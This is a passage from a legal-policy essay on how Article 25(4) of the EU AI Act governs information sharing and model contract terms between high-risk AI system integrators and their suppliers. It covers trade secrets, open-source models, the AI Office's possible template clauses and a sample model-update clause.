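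These agents can also call web services, such as search engines, whose operators don't know they are supplying a high-risk system. The integrator may not know beforehand which services the agent will use, so a written agreement is hardly feasible. The integrator can reduce the problem by restricting the agent to an approved list of services and recording every call. These measures won't reveal how a search engine ranks its results, but they let the integrator test the system with typical results and reconstruct what happened if something goes wrong.

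### Direct or link by link?

Each supplier could send its information directly to the integrator, or each company could pass it to its own customer until it reaches the integrator, under the chain of agreements that Schnurr proposes. In the Copilot example, the integrator would need two agreements to get the information directly and one to get it through the chain. If the financial adviser consists of four agents with models from four developers, and a fifth company sells the whole package, the integrator would need five agreements to get the information directly and still only one through the chain.

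Although Article 25(4) describes direct agreements, Schnurr prefers the link-by-link route because it needs fewer relationships, uses what each company knows about its own suppliers, and adapts when a supplier changes. It also follows existing commercial ties, so the companies have a reason to cooperate. This last argument seems the strongest, since a model developer has much more incentive to answer a cloud platform that brings it thousands of customers than to answer a small firm it has never heard of.

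This route is weak because the companies in the middle decide what to pass on, often without knowing what the integrator needs. A platform might leave out a remark about poor performance in Maltese because few of its customers would care. Each company in the chain also adds delay, which is a serious drawback after an incident. Some may have their own secrets to protect, or may even compete with the integrator. Schnurr wants official guidance on how far up the chain the requirements of Article 25(4) should extend.

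Different kinds of information can take different routes. Schnurr proposes that suppliers publish general facts about a part, such as its purpose and main functions, so that integrators can read them however many companies stand in between. Companies would then need to pass information along the supply chain mainly to answer questions about a particular system. For serious incidents, it would be better if the integrator could contact the model's developer directly.

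### Trade secrets

A supplier that the integrator can reach may still refuse to share information because it is a trade secret. Article 25(5) protects trade secrets in relation to paragraph 3 but not paragraph 4. The reference to paragraph 3 looks like a numbering mistake, because that paragraph only determines when a product manufacturer counts as the provider and doesn't require anyone to disclose anything. If so, the legislators left it uncorrected when they amended paragraphs 2 and 4 in July 2026.

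Suppliers therefore have to rely on Recital 88 of the EU AI Act, but even if this is a mistake, general trade-secret law still protects them. Information normally remains a trade secret when its owner shares it under a confidentiality agreement. The case is harder when an integrator cannot comply without the secret. Article 25(4) is meant to enable full compliance, which favours disclosure, and a recital cannot override an article. A court would probably expect the supplier to share the information in confidence, or to give equivalent assurance another way, rather than refuse.

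An integrator can often manage without source code and model weights, which Schnurr lists among the assets a supplier may want to protect. Performance figures are a more likely source of conflict, because integrators need them for Article 15 and suppliers may consider them commercially sensitive. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that companies can impede the Act's transparency obligations by claiming that even basic functions are proprietary. An integrator cannot easily dispute such a claim without seeing what the supplier is holding back.

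### What the Model Documentation Form supplies

A standard documentation form already exists for general-purpose AI models. It is part of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary code that providers can use to show they comply with Article 53. The code's Transparency Chapter, introduced by working group chairs Oliver and Bommasani, contains the Model Documentation Form. The form indicates which items are for the AI Office, which are for national authorities and which are for "downstream providers", meaning companies that intend to build the model into their AI systems.

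Downstream providers receive a general description of the model's architecture, the kinds of input and output it handles, its intended or prohibited uses, the types of system it suits and the technical requirements for integrating it. This is a good start for risk management. They also learn whether the model's data consists of text, images, audio or video, which broad sources it came from (such as web crawling or user data) and, in general terms, how the model provider cleaned and processed it.

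The more revealing items go only to the authorities, and only on request. They include how the provider obtained and selected the data, which languages, regions and subjects the data covers, and what the provider did to detect bias. The maker of a hiring tool would want this information to comply with Article 10. A national authority checking the tool can obtain it through the AI Office, so the authority may know more about the model's training data than the tool's maker does.

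The form has no fields for accuracy, robustness, security vulnerabilities, logs or incidents. It covers what the Act requires for every general-purpose model, including those that never become part of a high-risk system. Schnurr considers the form a natural starting point for written agreements, but expects high-risk uses to require more.

Companies that sign the code also promise to answer requests for information beyond the form if a downstream provider needs it to comply with the Act. They must publish a contact address for these requests and normally answer within 14 days, though they may still protect their trade secrets. For an integrator, such requests could be more valuable than the form, because they can cover subjects the form leaves out.

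The code's promise of an answer within fourteen days doesn't depend on a contract with the developer, so an integrator that rents a model through a cloud platform can write to the developer directly. It is less clear whether an integrator that builds on someone else's finished system, such as Copilot, counts as a downstream provider of the model inside it. Fourteen days is reasonable for questions about documentation but slow after a serious incident. The promise binds only companies that have signed the code, and it doesn't cover open models exempt under Article 53(2).

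### Open-source parts and the "open-source paradox"

Authors covered by the open-source exemption owe the integrator no information. Unlike a rented model, an open model can be run on the integrator's own computers, where the integrator can keep all the logs and stay with one version for as long as it likes. This avoids missing records and unannounced updates. But if the author has published nothing about the training data, the integrator may have no one it can oblige to explain it.

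Hacker and colleagues found this complaint among companies in a study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. They conducted 15 semi-structured interviews in September and October 2025 and held a workshop with 15 participants in October. They chose people from civil society and from small and large companies in fields such as banking, healthcare, cars and legal services. Two researchers coded the interviews without fixed categories and grouped some complaints under "value chain challenges".

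One of these was responsibility gaps. Many company representatives said that the Act doesn't settle who is accountable for what, especially after someone has fine-tuned a general-purpose model. BMW pointed out that only the original developer can meet some obligations, such as disclosing how well the model withstands cyberattacks, yet it is unclear who must meet them once another company has modified the model. Jungheinrich, which makes forklift trucks, described a "chicken-and-egg problem" in which a provider cannot supply all the necessary information because it doesn't know what the customer will use the system for. The same problem arises further up the chain, where a model developer cannot say which of its test results matter for hiring until someone tells it that the model will be used for hiring. This suggests that integrators have to share information too.

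The "open-source paradox" is that companies see open models as important for innovation but find them hard to use in high-risk systems because they know too little about the models' data and training. A small legal-technology company told the researchers that it had "no real insight" into how such models were trained.

The study is useful evidence that the problem exists, but it doesn't establish how common the problem is, because it doesn't report how many participants mentioned each issue. Its policy chapter says that participants repeatedly raised the lack of information about open models, but the findings quote only the legal-technology company on the subject. The German AI Association, an industry group, supported the study and gave the researchers access to its networks, which may have influenced who took part. The written-agreement duty did not yet apply, so companies were describing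 what they expected rather than what had happened when they asked a supplier for help.

Hacker and colleagues recommended requiring developers of general-purpose models to give integrators technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, reasonable access for testing, and information on training data that is relevant to bias. The list that the July 2026 amendment added to Article 25(2) is similar, but it doesn't apply to developers who supply only a model, and it has no separate item for training data.

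## What could the AI Office's model contract terms settle?

Article 25(4) doesn't list what a written agreement must contain, so each integrator has to work that out with each supplier. The AI Office could save integrators much of this work by publishing template clauses, but it is not obliged to.

### What the Act provides

Under the second subparagraph of Article 25(4), reproduced by the AI Act Service Desk, the AI Office "may develop and recommend" voluntary model terms for contracts between integrators and their suppliers. If it does, it must publish the terms free of charge in an easily usable electronic format and take into account contractual requirements that apply in specific sectors or business cases. For example, EU law on digital resilience already requires banks to include certain clauses in contracts with technology suppliers, and model terms for a credit-scoring system would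 have to fit alongside those.

The purpose, according to Recital 90 on the European Commission's help site, is to facilitate cooperation along the value chain.

The July 2026 amendment didn't change this subparagraph, which still mentions only suppliers of "tools, services, components or processes", not suppliers of AI systems or AI models. The omission probably has no practical effect, because the terms bind only companies that sign them, so their validity wouldn't depend on the AI Office's powers.

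### What Parliament wanted in 2023

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no model terms. Parliament's 2023 version added them and required the Commission to produce them. Before the plenary vote, the law firm Bird & Bird's *AI Act moves to plenary vote in European Parliament* said that under this text the Commission "will propose model clauses".

Parliament also wanted to ban certain unfair terms in contracts with small and medium-sized enterprises and startups. According to the National Law Review's *European Parliament Agrees on Position on the AI Act*, the ban would have covered terms that one party imposed unilaterally and that concerned the supply of parts for a high-risk system, or the remedies if something went wrong. One example was a term limiting the stronger party's liability for gross negligence. The law firm bpv Grigorescu's *New amendments to the proposal for a regulation on artificial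 intelligence* explains that such a term would not have bound the smaller company, so a startup that signed a vendor's standard contract could still have claimed compensation for a grossly negligent update.

Neither rule survived the negotiations with the Council. In the final compromise, which the member states' ambassadors endorsed on 2 February 2024, the recital said only that the Commission "could" develop model terms. Article 25 has never contained a ban on unfair terms, and the 2026 amendment didn't add one.

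Small integrators still have some protection from other laws. The EU's Data Act has a similar ban for contracts about access to data. That ban may help them against a data vendor, but not with most terms in a contract for a language model. Some national laws go further. German courts, for instance, can strike out unfair standard terms even in contracts between businesses.

### Where things stand in December 2026

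As of 24 November 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published a draft of the model terms, consulted on them or set a timetable. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on that date that the Commission was seeking feedback on a template for fundamental rights impact assessments, but mentioned no work on contract terms. The newsletter may have missed such work, but the Commission's December 2025 notice, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, doesn't mention it either. The notice lists eleven sets of guidelines for 2026, two of which include templates, but none for contracts.

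The list does include guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain. *EU Commission splits AI Act's guidelines on high-risk systems* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the AI Office had already told member states in September 2025 that it planned guidance on this subject. These guidelines have a firmer legal basis than the model terms, because under the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96*, the Commission "shall develop" guidelines on applying Article 25. The article sets a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on how the AI Act fits with product law, but none for the guidelines on Article 25. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), updated in July, gives no date for them either.

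The Commission doesn't appear to have published the value-chain guidelines by 24 November, so it will probably miss its 2026 target. It had already missed the 2 February 2026 deadline for its guidelines on which systems are high-risk, according to the IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, and published only a draft that spring.

The delay already matters, because companies are negotiating contracts that will still be running when the duty applies in December 2027. Schnurr noted in June 2026 that integrators were already asking their suppliers for clarity. Companies can use private templates in the meantime, such as SCL's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024), which is more than fifty pages long, but its clause on third-party suppliers to providers is only about a page.

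It would make sense for the Commission to finish the guidelines before the AI Office writes any terms, because a template can't settle who is under the duty, but whoever drafts it has to assume an answer. If the Commission accepts Schnurr's chain of agreements, the template needs a clause requiring each supplier to get information from its own suppliers. If the Commission expects direct agreements, integrators will need a short form they can send to a model developer they have never dealt with.

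### What useful terms would contain

Schnurr suggests that the terms should set out, for each of the integrator's obligations, how the supplier shares each category of information, depending on how sensitive it is. A supplier would publish general facts and state which version of its product they describe. It would give the integrator performance figures and test procedures in confidence. A regulator or a trusted private third party would check the most sensitive material, such as the supplier's internal procedures, without showing it to the integrator.

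The terms would also determine who has to start the exchange. Suppliers should volunteer information that the integrator can't know exists, such as a planned update. Integrators should ask for information that depends on their own product or on an event the supplier hasn't heard about. For a hiring tool built on a rented language model, the terms might look like this:

| Information | Route | Who starts |
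|---|---|---|
| The model's purpose, main functions and current version | Public | Supplier |
| The model's accuracy in each language, and how the supplier measured it | In confidence | Supplier, at signing |
| A planned update | In confidence | Supplier |
| Logs relating to a candidate who has complained | In confidence | Integrator |
| How the supplier obtained its training data | Third party | Integrator |

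The third-party route is the hardest to fit into Article 25(4), because the supplier owes its assistance to the integrator. Schnurr thinks a private third party could work, because it would check the supplier's evidence and report its conclusion to the integrator. The model terms could standardise that arrangement. If the supplier sends the information to a regulator instead, it owes the information to the regulator rather than the integrator. Schnurr accepts that the Act has no separate legal basis for this and proposes to solve the problem through guidance. That seems doubtful, since guidelines aren't binding and can't change who is owed a duty under the Act.

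A third party's conclusion also has to be specific enough to use. A statement that the training data was "adequate" wouldn't help the maker of a hiring tool tell whether the model works for Maltese applicants. Schnurr includes security vulnerabilities among the information that might go to a third party, but an integrator can't protect its product from a flaw it doesn't know about. The terms should at least guarantee the integrator a warning and a fix, even if the technical details stay confidential.

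Schnurr also wants integrators to tell suppliers about incidents involving the suppliers' products. The agreement could begin with a description of the integrator's system, so that the supplier knows which of its test results are relevant. A supplier might be reluctant to sign such a description, because on Schnurr's narrow reading it would help to bring the supplier under the duty.

Finally, he recommends that agreements cover what happens when a supplier can't or won't provide what the integrator needs. A cloud platform that can't get an answer from a model's developer could offer extra access for testing instead. If a supplier has the information but withholds it, the integrator needs a right to compensation or a way out of the contract.

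A clause on model updates could combine several of these elements:

> The Supplier shall give the Integrator 30 days' notice before it changes the Model. The notice shall include the new version number, a summary of the changes and the Supplier's test results for both versions. The Integrator may test the new version during this period. If accuracy on the test in Annex A falls by more than two percentage points, overall or for any group listed there, the Supplier shall answer questions about the cause within five working days and keep the old version available for a further 90 days. The Supplier may fix a serious security flaw without notice, but shall inform the Integrator within 24 hours. If the Supplier breaches this clause, the Integrator may end the contract without penalty and recover the cost of retesting.

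The numbers are illustrative, and a medical device might need stricter ones. A fixed threshold is crude, because a fall of 1.9 points can also harm people, but it spares the parties an argument over whether each change is "significant". Schnurr makes a similar case for thresholds in official guidance, arguing that an imprecise measure may be better than open-ended uncertainty. The clause mentions groups because a model can become less accurate for older applicants while its overall score stays the same. It relies on the integrator's own test because the vendor of a general-purpose model has no reason to measure how well the model ranks job applicants.

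The integrator also needs the notice for a legal reason. An unforeseen change that affects a high-risk system's compliance is a "substantial modification", and the provider must then repeat the conformity assessment. A supplier's update could be such a change, and thirty days' notice would give the integrator time to check whether it is.

Vendors would probably object most to keeping the old version available, because running two versions costs money. The cost per customer is lower if the vendor offers everyone the same 90 days, which is easier to arrange if all customers use the same template.

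### The model clauses for public buyers

The EU already has one set of model clauses for AI contracts, the MCC-AI, but they are for public organisations that buy AI systems from outside suppliers. According to *Standard EU model contractual AI clauses* from Living-in.EU, a network for digital cities and communities, legal experts drafted an earlier version, and groups within the network reviewed it with the Commission's industry department and a group of large public buyers. A Commission-supported community of practice on AI procurement published the current version on 5 March 2025. Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* describes two templates, one for high-risk systems and one for other systems, with a commentary on how to use them.

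The MCC-AI are meant for different contracts from the model terms that Article 25(4) envisages. A city that buys a finished system for sorting benefit applications would use the MCC-AI in its contract with the system's provider. The Article 25(4) terms would cover that provider's contracts with the suppliers of its language model, data and tools. The MCC-AI also aren't a recommendation from the AI Office. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) includes a disclaimer describing them as a working document that doesn't reflect the Commission's official position.

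The clauses could still help integrators indirectly. A provider that has promised a city certain documentation has a strong reason to demand the same from its suppliers. The city can also make the clauses a condition of the contract, whereas a small integrator can rarely dictate terms to the vendor of a language model.

The clauses have drawn criticism even for public buyers. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells examined a version from before the Act was final. He warned against assuming that the clauses would ensure trustworthy and accountable AI, and concluded that "much more is needed than mere reliance" on them. The same warning applies to the Article 25(4) terms. A clause that requires "appropriate" test results leaves the parties to decide which results are appropriate, and a small integrator may not have the expertise to judge. The AI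 Office could help by adding worked examples for common products such as hiring tools, but someone would still have to understand the results.

### Bargaining power and other limits

The terms are voluntary, and the integrators that would benefit most have the least power to insist on them. A startup that rents a language model usually accepts the vendor's standard contract online. If it asks for the update clause, the vendor can refuse, and the startup can switch only if a competitor offers a similar model on better terms. Schnurr expects the market to help, because integrators have an incentive to choose suppliers that support their compliance. But makers of high-risk systems may account for only a small share of a large vendor's sales. He concedes that unequal power and information may prevent the parties from resolving every issue, and that voluntary cooperation may break down after a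 serious incident. He therefore thinks official guidance, and in some cases mechanisms beyond contracts, may be needed.

Parliament's ban on unfair terms would have solved only part of this problem, because it could have removed a harsh term from a contract but not added a missing one. For example, a vendor would have lost its protection against claims for gross negligence, but it could still have offered a contract with no promise to announce updates.

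Even so, voluntary terms could influence companies that never negotiate. Vendors need some written agreement with makers of high-risk systems, and vendors that also risk a fine would find it safest to use wording the AI Office has recommended. A shared template would also be cheaper for both sides. The startup wouldn't need a lawyer to draft its requests, and the vendor could prepare one set of answers for all its customers. If a dispute arose over what information was "necessary", a court or authority would probably look at the AI Office's terms, so a vendor that offered much less would have to explain why. Schnurr similarly points out that the defaults that authorities set affect the parties' bargaining positions, and therefore what they agree to.

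This is a good argument for publishing terms, but it depends on their content. If the template promised only a summary of each update, vendors could cite it when refusing to share test results. Weak terms could leave a well-advised integrator worse off than no terms at all. The argument is also weaker for vendors that supply only data or tools, since they probably can't be fined.

The model terms cannot bind an author covered by the open-source exemption. The volunteer who maintains an integrator's CV parser, for example, is free to ignore them. If a company sells support for the parser, the integrator could sign the terms with that company, but the company may know little about how the volunteer trained the model. The terms would be more useful for open language models, whose developers are not exempt. The AI Office could write a short version for those developers to use as their standing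 terms.
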